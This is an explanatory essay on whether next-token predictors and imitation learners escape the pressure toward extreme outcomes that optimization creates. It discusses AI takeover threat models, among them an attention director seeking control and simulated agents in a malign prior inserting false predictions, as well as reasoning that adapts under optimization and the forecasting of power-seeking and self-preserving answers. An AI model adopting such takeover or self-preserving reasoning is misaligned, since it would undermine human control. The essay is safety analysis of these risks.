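# Whether Imitation-Trained and Predictive Models Avoid Being Driven to Extremes

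## Prediction, imitation and optimization: what the question means

Developers first train a large language model on a very large collection of text until it assigns accurate probabilities to what comes next. A program can then write new text by repeatedly sampling from those probabilities. Other systems search for the action that most raises a score. Much of the older worry about dangerous AI concerns these systems, because the highest scores often occur in unusual cases that the designers never examined, where the score may be badly wrong.

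Prediction and imitation seem to avoid this problem. A system that copies what people do is not trying to maximize a score, so it should do strange things about as often as people do. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even advanced imitators of humans would likely not cause human extinction, and they answer six published arguments to the contrary. Whether a similar conclusion holds for the AI systems people use depends on what developers do with the predictor after training it.

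### How a next-token predictor learns and writes

Text reaches a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training compares those probabilities with the token that really came next, and the yardstick is log loss, also known as cross-entropy. For a text of T tokens,

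log loss = −(1/T) × Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual token xₜ after seeing the ones before it. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains each term as a "surprisal": the less probability the model gave to the token that came, the bigger the penalty. In natural logarithms, a token at even odds costs 0.69 (the unit is the nat) and a token at one in a hundred costs 4.6. The training program works out which way to nudge the model's weights, its adjustable numbers, so that this figure falls, nudges them, and repeats the step a very large number of times. The result is a base model: a model trained only to predict the next piece of its data, before any further training toward a goal or reward.

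Average log loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose that 70 per cent of the writers in the data answer "yes" to some question and 30 per cent answer "no". A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 nats. A model that gives it 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39 nats, because its loss is so large whenever a writer says "no". The objective therefore doesn't favour putting extra probability on the most common answer, or on the best one.

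To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats with the model's new probabilities for the next token. If the first token has probability 0.6 and the second has probability 0.5 given the first, the text opens with that pair 30 per cent of the time. Karan and Du (2025) explain in *Reasoning with Sampling* that drawing token by token is equivalent to drawing a whole text from the model's distribution over texts. This equivalence fails when the probabilities are altered before each draw, as they are in many products.

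A model's training objective and output leave open what happens inside it. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training to evolution, which shaped human brains for reproduction, though a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. The essay also describes how Anthropic's researchers studied the way their model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that Claude represents quantities along helix-like curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them using rotations. So "it only predicts" is true of the training objective, but the model could produce its odds by almost any process, including planning if that is needed to predict someone who plans.

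### Imitators and maximizers

An imitation learner is a system trained to act as a demonstrator would in the same situation. The demonstrator can be a person or another program. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) treats both the imitator and the demonstrator as policies, which are rules for picking actions given everything that has happened so far. If the demonstrator takes some action one time in five after a certain history, a perfect imitator also takes it one time in five after that history.

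A base model fits this description if each token counts as an action and the writers of its training data count as the demonstrators, though these writers are unusually varied. The fit is imperfect. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) distinguishes copying the people in the data from predicting people in general, since a predictor can also estimate what someone who appears nowhere in its data would write. A predictor therefore has a way to exceed its demonstrators' abilities that plain imitation lacks.

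A maximizer takes the action with the highest score, regardless of how often anyone else takes it. In practice the score is a measurable proxy for what the designers want, such as a passed test or the rating from a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict human judgements.

Developers build maximizers, and keep adding optimization to predictors, because imitation limits how well a model can perform. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) compares an imitation learner with a cautious agent that pursues reward under a human mentor. The imitator should mostly act only as the mentor would, which makes it safe but also limits it to roughly the mentor's level. The agent should do somewhat better than the mentor. The informal argument for this is that humans very often overlook patterns in their surroundings that are 99 per cent likely to be real.

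The danger in the added optimization is tail-seeking pressure, which is the tendency of a selection process to favour rare options because extreme scores, including mistaken ones, are found among them. Suppose a demonstrator picks evenly among 1,000 possible plans for a task. Of these, 999 are harmless and have correct proxy scores between 0 and 10. The other plan is harmful and should score far below zero, but its proxy score is 12. A faithful imitator picks the harmful plan about once in 1,000 tries, while a system that maximizes the proxy score picks it every time.

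The proxy here is correct for 99.9 per cent of the plans, so an inspector who checked fifty at random would miss the fault 95 times in 100. If only one plan in a million were harmful, the imitator's risk would drop a thousandfold, but the maximizer would still pick that plan every time, provided its search reached that far. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) make the general point about agents trained on reward in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. If the reward departs even rarely from what the designers really want, the outcome can be very bad.

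But the example favours the imitator, because its proxy overrates the harmful plan. If the proxy had scored that plan correctly, the maximizer would never have chosen it, while the imitator would still have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing it on each try, or a 63 per cent chance of choosing it at least once in 1,000 tries. The imitator's rate also depends entirely on its demonstrator, so it would be zero with a careful demonstrator and could be one in three with a reckless one. A maximizer chooses a harmful plan only if that plan scores highest, and then it does so every time. Whether this is better than imitation depends on how the score behaves at its extremes, which its designers usually understand least.

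Computer security has a version of the same idea. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that keeping a system out of weird states is far harder when some process selects for those states than when they come up by accident, and that this selection matters more than the presence of an enemy. The 1,000 plans are a small example, since the imitator picks the harmful plan only by accident, while the maximizer's procedure selects it. Some procedures select only a little, such as best-of-n, which draws n samples from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

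### Two senses of "rare"

"Rare" can mean improbable, so that the base model seldom produces such an output in plain sampling, or untested, so that nobody has tried such a thing in the world and seen what follows. The case for imitators goes wrong when people confuse the two meanings.

The probability of an output doesn't determine whether it is harmful. If someone asks a model for a random forty-digit number, the reply has a probability of around one in 10⁴⁰ and is harmless. Nearly every long text is improbable as an exact string: 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half, have a joint probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Improbability is therefore only worth discussing for kinds of output, such as "a plan that deletes the backups", whose probability is the sum over many different wordings. A probable output can also be risky. A command that clears out old log files is very common in a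 model's training data, but someone may run it on a hospital's new records system, where no one has run it before.

The harmful plan among the 1,000 is improbable and likely untested too, which would explain the error in the proxy, since its builders had no example of that sort to correct it with. Tail-seeking pressure connects the two senses because a score's worst overestimates tend to be in cases no one has checked, and selecting for the highest score favors those cases. A faithful imitator avoids that pressure but can still encounter untested situations, since these can arise without the model causing them. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, treats this as the basic difficulty of alignment in *An Alien Mind*. As models get smarter, people put them in environments less and less like the ones in training, and the values the models learned may fail to carry over.

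### Measuring the distance from a base model

Every way of using a predictor that departs from plain sampling turns the base model's distribution, p, into some other distribution, q. The amplification cap is the largest factor by which a procedure can multiply the probability of any outcome relative to the base model:

M = the maximum, over all outcomes x, of q(x) / p(x)

Plain sampling has a cap of 1. The maximizer in the example raises one plan's probability from 0.001 to 1, a factor of 1,000. A cap is useful because a limit on every single outcome also limits every kind of outcome. If the base model does a certain harmful thing one time in a million and the procedure has a cap of 100, the harm happens at most one time in 10,000. The same cap gives no protection against something the base model does one time in twenty. It also matters whether the cap applies to single tokens or whole outputs,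 because a procedure that can at most double the probability of each token can multiply the probability of a ten-token phrase by 1,024.

KL divergence measures, in nats, how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(q‖p) = Σₓ q(x) × log( q(x) / p(x) )

KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the amplification over outcomes drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and for the maximizer in the example it is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. KL divergence never exceeds the logarithm of the cap, so a low cap guarantees a low divergence, but a low divergence does not guarantee low amplification. If a procedure raises an outcome's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred and shrinks everything else in proportion, that outcome is amplified 10,000-fold, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats. Developers commonly use KL divergence as the penalty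 that keeps a model near its base during later training, so a rare outcome can become much more likely while the penalty stays small.

Base-model training already involves KL divergence. A model's average log loss on fresh text equals the text's irreducible uncertainty plus KL(data‖model), so lowering the loss brings the model's probabilities closer to the data's.

### The predictor as an ingredient

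The leading systems of 2026 are predictors that have been trained extensively with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a reward for them and is adjusted to earn more. According to *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025), the dominant recipe for reasoning models is next-token pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning (more prediction, on chosen examples), then reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this last stage teaches a model, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Kaplan also notes that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage.

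Reinforcement learning changes what the model learns from. According to *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), the predictive stages fit a fixed body of outside data, whereas reinforcement learning works on the model's own outputs. The target becomes whichever of those outputs scored well, rather than text someone else wrote. Because this process selects outputs by a proxy score, it can introduce pressure toward extremes even if the base model had none.

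It is hard to say exactly how much each training stage contributes to a finished system, but reinforcement learning's share is not small. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) interprets OpenAI's figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and infers that nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining.

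The predictor has since started to improve quickly again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to the log-perplexity (another name for log loss) of OpenAI's models on text held out from training. It fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. The held-out text is a small sample from OpenAI's own codebase, so the exact ratio of the two rates may not mean much. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the predictor is still the main source of a system's intelligence and that the other methods mostly harness it.

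Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning brings out what the base model could already do. Karan and Du sampled from small base models in a way that favours whole answers to which the model assigns high probability. With no further training, this nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and beat it on some tasks outside mathematics. If large systems behave similarly, a good part of the later training amplifies existing abilities. That is only mildly comforting, because the maximizer's harmful plan in the example was also on the base model's list from the start.

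Developers also can't count on a predictor's good behavior to survive later training. One approach to alignment tries to anchor a model in the well-behaved part of its pretraining data, but Pachocki says this approach is not robust to further optimization pressure. With enough training on very hard objectives, a model whose reasoning looks aligned can learn to adapt that reasoning to reach the goal. Pachocki believes that recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model likely included a case of this.

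## Why a pure predictor does not search for extremes

Pachocki's warning is about what later training does to a predictor. Before that training, a model that only predicts has protection against pressure to seek extremes, and most of that protection comes from how log loss is calculated.

### What training does to an unlikely act

Let p be how often the demonstrators perform some act in some situation, and q the probability that the model gives it. A language model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, one for each option, and raising an option's logit raises its probability. The slope of the average log loss with respect to that logit is simply

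q − p

Training adjusts the logit to reduce the loss, so it lowers the act's probability when the model's estimate is above the demonstrators' frequency, raises it when the estimate is below, and leaves it unchanged when the two match. The gradient does not depend on how good the act would be or how highly a judge would rate it.

Training on reward has a different slope. If R is the act's score and A is the average score of the model's current outputs, the average score rises with the act's logit at a rate of

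q × (R − A)

The harmful plan among the 1,000 has a mistaken proxy score of 12. Suppose the other plans average 5. If a predictor already gives the harmful plan the demonstrators' probability of 0.001, the slope is zero and training leaves that probability unchanged. With reward training from the same starting point, the slope is about 0.007 in the plan's favour. It stays positive as long as any other plan has some probability, so training continues until the harmful plan is nearly certain.

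This protection is weaker than it looks when the act is very rare. Suppose demonstrators do something once in a million times, and an imperfect model gives it one chance in a thousand. The mistake adds only about 0.001 nats to the average loss in that situation, so a model can have an excellent loss and still be a thousand times too likely to do something terrible. Only more data about that kind of situation would correct the error, and such data may be scarce. Still, unlike a maximizer's errors, the predictor's errors have no particular tendency to fall on acts that a proxy overrates.

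### The simple argument for imitators

Cohen and Hutter, in *AI Magazine*, use this property to argue that advanced imitators would very probably not take control and let humanity die out. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would then accept everyone's death. An imitator that did these things would therefore be a terrible imitation that anyone could tell apart from a person, and advanced imitators imitate well.

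Better training helps a pure predictor, but it makes a maximizer search more thoroughly for a proxy's mistakes. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts disaster bears the burden of proof and should have to make every step of the story plausible.

A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum post that linked to Cohen and Hutter's paper agreed that imitators are probably safe but objected to the paper's reasoning. The commenter argued that no human has ever controlled the world because none could, which is little evidence of what humans would do if they could. There is "zero data" on a person who suddenly has that power, and so none on a faithful copy of one. The commenter's own reason for thinking imitators were probably safe was that they would be too weak to take over.

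Another participant replied that a random person given $10 million would not take large risks to get $10 trillion, that people usually gain power gradually, and that a good imitator would share both habits. The participant added that there would be many imitators, none suddenly far ahead of the rest. The critic accepted the point about risk but did not change position on motives, and guessed that more than a tenth of people would take the $10 trillion without broad consent if they could get away with it.

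The critic seems right that history is weak evidence about motives. But this objection mostly weakens the first half of the argument. Wanting to rule people is fairly common, but extinction would require wanting everyone dead, which is rare. The argument also isn't meant to cover smaller harms. People commit fraud and write malicious software, and a good imitator will do so at about the same rate.

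### Could the machinery of prediction want something?

In most of the paper's counterarguments, some part of a very good predictor has a goal and takes control of the whole predictor. The goal comes from the humans being copied in some of these arguments and from the work of predicting in three others, which would therefore apply even if every demonstrator were morally perfect.

The attention-director argument comes from Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), an essay about a popular proposal to build an AI that only answers questions and so has no need of goals. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", since it must choose what to learn and how to pick one answer out of an immense number of possible ones. Cohen and Hutter restate the argument for imitators:

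1. Imitating people means predicting what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to attend to and which thoughts to think.
3. Those decisions must serve a goal, which is an accurate prediction.
4. Most goals are best served by first gaining complete control over humanity and its resources.
5. The part that directs attention will recognize this and act on it.

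Cohen and Hutter object to the word "most" in step 4. It is plausible for long-term goals, but a prediction is finished almost at once. Their main objection is to step 5. To plan a takeover, the attention director would need a model of the world in which its choices affect things outside the computer. But it has only seen its choices affect the calculation around it. A much simpler model, in which they affect nothing else, fits everything it has seen, and a learner that prefers simple explanations will settle on it. An odd calculation might disturb the hardware and, through it, the surroundings. But engineers work hard to prevent this, and the attention director would have to exploit such a leak before ever observing one.

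Cohen and Hutter argue that the larger model requires more than knowledge of Earth, even though a good predictor of humans must know a great deal about Earth, and Earth contains the computer. A description of Earth contains only the choice the attention director actually makes. To compare options, the attention director must also work out what would follow from choices it does not make, and this requires an added rule that overwrites the state of one particular machine with each option in turn.

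The amount of complexity the rule adds is unknown, and it might be quite small for a predictor that already understands computers. The stronger argument is that the rule does not improve accuracy, so training does not favor it.

In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, a reader proposed a system that only updates a giant probability distribution as data comes in, and compared it to gzip, a file-compression program, running on an extremely large computer. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the system searched arbitrary programs for the best compressor and the one it found contained a self-improving AI, or code that took over other machines over the internet. The reader conceded that this could be a problem but had something narrower in mind. Yudkowsky then asked whether the narrower system could work out Newton's laws, since otherwise it would fall well short of what people wanted from such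 a machine.

Today's language models fall between the two. Training searches an enormous space of possible networks, some of them very capable, but each one performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and then outputs probabilities. It cannot reach the internet during that arithmetic. This rules out the simplest version of the worry for a single prediction, but not for a system whose predictions control tools.

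### Demons in the prior

Christiano's much stranger argument, from 2016, starts from an idealized predictor that uses the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior. This predictor treats every computer program as a possible source of its data and gives a program of L bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. It then drops the programs whose output doesn't match the data so far and predicts with the rest.

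Some of those programs simulate whole universes, some of which contain intelligent life. Scientists there may realize that a predictor elsewhere could be running their universe as a hypothesis and using the output to make decisions. They could then influence the predictor's world by first making their universe's output match, say, a record of human behaviour on Earth. Once the predictor relied on that output, they could insert a few well-timed false predictions, perhaps ones that led people to build an AI serving the scientists' own interests. Cohen and Hutter call this the Cartesian-demon argument, after the demon that Descartes imagined might be faking all his experiences.

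Xu argues in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that many of the programs in the prior will contain agents with preferences, and that if the simplest way to predict a person is to use such a program, those agents control part of the prediction. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes a universe called Adversaria, whose inhabitants simulate the worlds of important decision makers and interfere just after the important decisions.

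Cohen and Hutter accept that such hypotheses are coherent but deny that they would have much weight. The beings cannot know in advance which record to imitate, so they must pick at random from some range of important and exploitable worlds, and they happen to pick this one. But a second program, with no beings in it, could pick from the same range directly. It would explain the data just as well, and Cohen and Hutter argue that it would be shorter. They add that if the version with the beings were simpler, people ought to believe it about their own lives.

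Cohen and Christiano had already argued about this online. Cohen roughly estimated that the full chain, in which life arises, guesses how its universe produces output, decides to imitate and then decides to cheat, would take 96 bits, compared with 30 for the direct program. The 66-bit gap means the demons start with about 7 × 10¹⁹ times less weight. Cohen's ranges were wide. The guess about the output alone could take anywhere from 18 to 150 bits, and Cohen later lowered the central estimate for that step from 40 to 25.

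Cohen and Christiano disagreed mainly about that guess. Cohen argued that nothing inside a simulated universe could show its inhabitants which part of it becomes output. Christiano replied that they wouldn't need to know, because they could easily set up signals in many likely places at once. The honest hypothesis needs a similar amount of extra description, since it must single out one particular camera on one particular planet. Christiano also thought that a program searching for deliberate signals would probably be shorter than one searching for important predictions. Nobody has written any of these programs, so the figures are intuitions about their length, and I don't expect more arithmetic of this kind to settle the disagreement.

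## How an imitator reaches unfamiliar situations without seeking them

Ordinary mistakes can lead an imitator into situations its demonstrator never faced, even if nothing misleads it on purpose, as Christiano's demons would have to. Its training examples come from situations the demonstrator encountered, but once the imitator acts, its own choices determine what it sees next. One mistake can put it in a situation with no examples to copy, where another mistake is more likely. Researchers call this compounding error.

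### How the errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total loss from these errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the imitator departs from the demonstrator's choice, measured in situations from the demonstrator's own runs. In the worst case, the imitator never recovers from its first error and incurs a loss of 1 at that step and every later one.

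The chance that the first error comes at step t is at most ε, and an error there costs at most T − t + 1. Adding this up over all the steps gives

extra cost ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2 ≤ T²ε

For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. The bound T²ε is 10 lost steps out of 100, about twice the 5.05 given by the sum in the middle. If the imitator instead recovers at once, each error loses only one step. The expected loss is then at most Tε, or 0.1 steps, which is a hundredth of the first bound at the same error rate.

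The total cost can grow in proportion to T or to T², depending on whether recovery is possible and whether the imitator has learned how to recover. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound of uTε, where u is the most that one wrong choice can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. When a good driver can steer back from any small swerve, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. When one wrong turn ruins the whole trip, u can be as large as T, and the bound becomes T²ε. This bound also requires ε to be measured in the situations the imitator reaches, which ordinary training data doesn't cover.

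### Asking the demonstrator about the imitator's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), first trains an imitator on the demonstrator's runs. The imitator then acts, and the demonstrator labels each situation the imitator reached with the right choice. DAgger adds these labeled situations to the old data, trains a new imitator on all of it, and repeats the cycle.

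"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" reports a test of DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A person supplied the correct steering. With ordinary imitation, extra demonstration laps brought no improvement, because they were all much alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of training and never fell after fifteen.

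In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that could see the game's internal state and always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. An imitator trained only on the planner's play often ended up pressed against an obstacle. The planner had never been in that position, so the data contained no examples of how to get out. DAgger collected many examples from those positions, and later imitators learned to get unstuck.

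DAgger needs a setting where failure does little harm. The game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, and the early imitators fell off many times before the later ones stopped falling. DAgger also needs a demonstrator patient enough to label thousands of situations.

### When a long task matters less, and when it matters more

The square in T²ε comes from holding ε fixed as the task gets longer, which may be too pessimistic. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) reviews the theory for discrete actions, such as chess moves or words in a sentence. For these actions, the penalty for length is polynomial at worst, and training on log loss can remove it entirely in some situations.

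A rough calculation suggests that longer tasks need not make an imitator more likely to slip. Suppose the learner has n demonstrations of T steps each and one rule governs every step. It then has nT examples of the rule, so its error rate per step, ε, might fall in proportion to 1/(nT). The chance of any slip during a run is roughly Tε, which would then depend on n and not on T. Longer tasks give the imitator more chances to slip, but they also contain proportionally more examples. These effects wouldn't cancel if the errors came from a model too small to learn the rule, because more examples wouldn't reduce them.

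Continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel or the force in a robot's joint, are much harder to imitate than chess moves, because an imitator can match a chess move exactly but will always miss an angle by a little. Simchowitz and colleagues study stable systems, in which the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially fast. They prove that even in these systems, when both the demonstrator and the imitator are smooth and predictable, the imitator's errors in use can exceed its errors on the demonstrator's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. If a deviation grew by 10 per cent at each step, for example, an initial error of 0.001 would be almost 14 after 100 steps.

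The proof uses two possible worlds that can't be told apart from the demonstrations. The demonstrator's corrections steady the system in one world and would destabilize it in the other. An imitator that did nothing would be stable in both but would imitate poorly, and one that copies the corrections well will be wrong in one of the worlds. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing or acting at random eventually beat every trained imitator.

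Some imitators escape this result. Committing to several actions at a time and choosing actions with a more elaborate kind of randomness both help, and both are already common in robotics. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of situations also help. But if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in its errors in the worst case.

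### Loops in generated text

Language models choose among discrete tokens, so they belong to the milder case, but they still drift on long runs. The best-measured form of this drift is the repetition loop, in which a model repeats the same passage, often until it reaches its output limit.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave contest mathematics problems to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. They counted a response as looping if some string of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. Across several sampling temperatures, loops were most common when the model always took the most probable token. In that setting, the small model OpenThinker3 looped in 30 per cent of its responses, while the larger teacher model, whose output it had been trained to imitate, looped in 4 per cent. A perfect copy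 would loop no more often than its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute most of the student's looping to errors in learning.

A student trained to imitate can fall into repetition with no score involved. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the right next step 70 per cent of the time and restates an earlier fact 30 per cent of the time. The student can't tell which of five possible next steps is right. It then minimises log loss by splitting the 0.7 evenly, giving each step 0.14, while restating the fact, which is easy to learn, keeps its 0.3. Restating is now the student's most likely move, even though the teacher was more likely to take the right next step. If the student restates the fact, it faces the same decision again and may well restate it again.

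Once a loop starts, it tends to strengthen. Pipis and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on a path-finding puzzle and made one training example in a thousand a path that went round in circles. This barely changed how the networks began a puzzle. But after a network had gone round a few times, its probability of going round again climbed towards 1. That was a reasonable prediction, because almost every training path that had circled that many times kept circling. So a model can predict accurately from the text before it and still fail to leave a bad stretch of text that it wrote itself.

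The teacher could often do better from the same position. In one case, Pipis and colleagues cut a student's response just before its final loop and had the teacher continue it. The teacher made substantial progress without getting stuck. DAgger exploits this situation, in which the demonstrator knows how to recover but the imitator has never seen it done.

Loops also occur in base models. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built 700 problems meant to provoke loops, such as square roots to hundreds of digits and logical paradoxes. Three base models looped on 16 to 22 per cent of these, nearly always by repeating digits. On two ordinary sets of hard questions, the same models looped on at most 3 or 4 per cent. Most of the reasoning models looped more than the base models, and one reached 62 per cent. Loops of repeated sentences occurred mostly in the reasoning models.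 Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most robust of the commercial systems tested, looped on 5 to 7 per cent.

Small tests easily miss this kind of failure. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, looped in two of ten attempts at a long task in Chinese, but in none of three attempts in a smaller test. A model that loops one time in five will pass a three-sample test about half the time.

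The usual patch for repetition loops lowers the probability of any token that the text already contains, which can damage the rest of the output. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a strong penalty turned the refusal "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus" because the model had already used the normal wording. The same setting broke the syntax in most attempts at one programming task. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), Weidmann, Roush and colleagues instead target the repetition of whole sequences. This roughly halved the loop rate in models with 70 and 120 billion weights and left their scores on standard tests intact. Neither patch corrects the learning errors that led to the loops.

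### An imitator that asks for help

Much of the world can't restart after a crash the way a game can. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda design an imitator for a world that never resets, where it must avoid disasters while still learning.

The imitator keeps a list of candidate models of the demonstrator. Each has a weight that depends on how well it has predicted the demonstrator's choices so far. At every step the imitator considers the candidates with the most weight, and a setting called α determines how far down the list it goes. Its probability of taking each action is the lowest that any of these candidates assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that it asks the demonstrator to choose instead.

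Suppose two candidates remain. If one gives action A a probability of 0.7 and action B 0.3, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator uses the lower probability for each action. It takes A 60 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, and asks for help the other 10 per cent. If the candidates disagree sharply, with one giving A 0.9 and B 0.1 and the other the reverse, the lower probability is 0.1 for both actions, and the imitator asks for help 80 per cent of the time. If any candidate gives a drastic action zero probability, the imitator will never take that action on its own.

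If the true demonstrator is among the candidates under consideration, this limits how much the imitator can amplify an action's probability at each step. The imitator can't choose an action by itself more often than the demonstrator would. Including the steps on which the demonstrator chooses, an action's probability is at most 1 + θ times what it would be if the demonstrator were always in charge, where θ is the chance of asking for help. A single step can therefore at most double an action's probability, and the maximum factor approaches 1 as θ approaches 0.

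Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum of θ³ over an endless run has a finite expected value, so requests for help must become rarer, though they may never stop. They also prove that an event that would be unlikely if the demonstrator acted throughout stays unlikely when the imitator acts in its place.

In the toy example, a travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Each client wants a particular mix of features and will quit if they notice the wrong one. The imitator began with about half a million candidate models of the agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, roughly 4 per cent of the occasions when a client needed a restaurant, and no client quit.

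The guarantee about unlikely events is much weaker than this result. Its limit tightens only with a power of the logarithm of the event's probability, and it loosens steeply as α gets smaller. With the α of the toy example, as I read the formula, it gives no useful limit for any event likelier than 1 in 10^(10¹⁴). The proof also assumes that one of the candidates matches the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge is often unrealistic for a computer model of a real demonstrator. Someone also has to be available to answer, which is awkward for a system that makes thousands of choices a minute.

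### Rare events at scale

Even an imitator that never drifts will do rare things if it runs often enough. If each run has probability ε of some event, N runs produce Nε cases on average. A behaviour that occurs once in a million runs has a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 runs, but will occur about 1,000 times in a billion. Finding no failures in 1,000 runs is weak evidence, because that result is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 0.3 per cent, or nearly 3 million failures in a billion runs.

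Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, propose a way to estimate such risks from small tests in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Each prompt has some probability of eliciting the bad behaviour, and measuring that probability is informative even when no output in the test shows the behaviour. Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and the paper finds that these highest values grow in a regular way with the number of prompts. If Q is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then −log Q is approximately a power of n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q by about the same factor.

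Suppose the worst prompt in 100 elicits the behaviour once in a million tries, and the worst in 1,000 once in 10,000 tries. Written as a power of ten, the number of tries needed has gone from an exponent of 6 to an exponent of 4, a fall of one third. If the exponent keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have an exponent of about 2.7, which means it elicits the behaviour about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 will elicit it about once in 60. The actual method fits a line through the ten highest values in the test, so its forecasts are sensitive to which prompts happened to be included.

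The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly by measuring the probability of one particular harmful answer. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent across all the test sizes. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores did so in 72 per cent.

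They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions when given different instructions about its role. The forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average. The questions were artificial, and a model's answers may not match what it would do in an open-ended task.

Two limits matter more here. The largest forecast covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test it was based on, while a popular product may receive billions a day. The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same mix as the tested ones, so it can predict improbable outputs in familiar kinds of situations, but not what happens when people use a model in a new kind.

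### Drift and search

Compounding error and scale both bring an imitator to unfamiliar situations, and the results can be as bad as anything an optimizer produces. Unlike pressure toward extremes, neither favours the options that a proxy overrates. Suppose a careful demonstrator choosing among the 1,000 plans never picks the harmful one. An imitator that makes a mistake once in 100 tries, and then picks a plan at random, will choose the harmful plan once in 100,000 tries. If it makes mistakes a tenth as often, it will choose that plan once in a million tries.

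Drift follows patterns, however. The kart kept leaving the track in places its demonstrations didn't cover, Mario kept getting stuck against obstacles, and language models fall into repetition far more often than most other kinds of nonsense. These tendencies come from gaps in the data and from what is easy to learn, so they would match a proxy's errors only by coincidence or if the same gap in the data had caused both.

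People can also search for outputs that the model rarely produces. If 100,000 different prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of drawing out dangerous instructions, someone who tries them all has a 63 per cent chance of success. The model samples from its usual distribution each time, and the person keeps the answer that worked.

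## Optimization copied from the people and agents being predicted

The people who wrote a model's training data try things and keep what works when they haggle, debug programs and plan campaigns. A model can't predict their writing well without some representation of their goals, so it can produce goal-directed text even if it has no goal of its own.

### Predicting someone who wants something

Suppose a chess record stops at a position with 30 legal moves, one of which wins immediately. A model that represents the rules but not the goal of the game gives each move equal probability, so its log loss is 3.4 nats if the player makes the winning move. A model that also represents the player as trying to win might give that move a probability of 0.9, for a loss of only 0.1 nats. Log loss therefore favours models that represent people's goals wherever people act for reasons.

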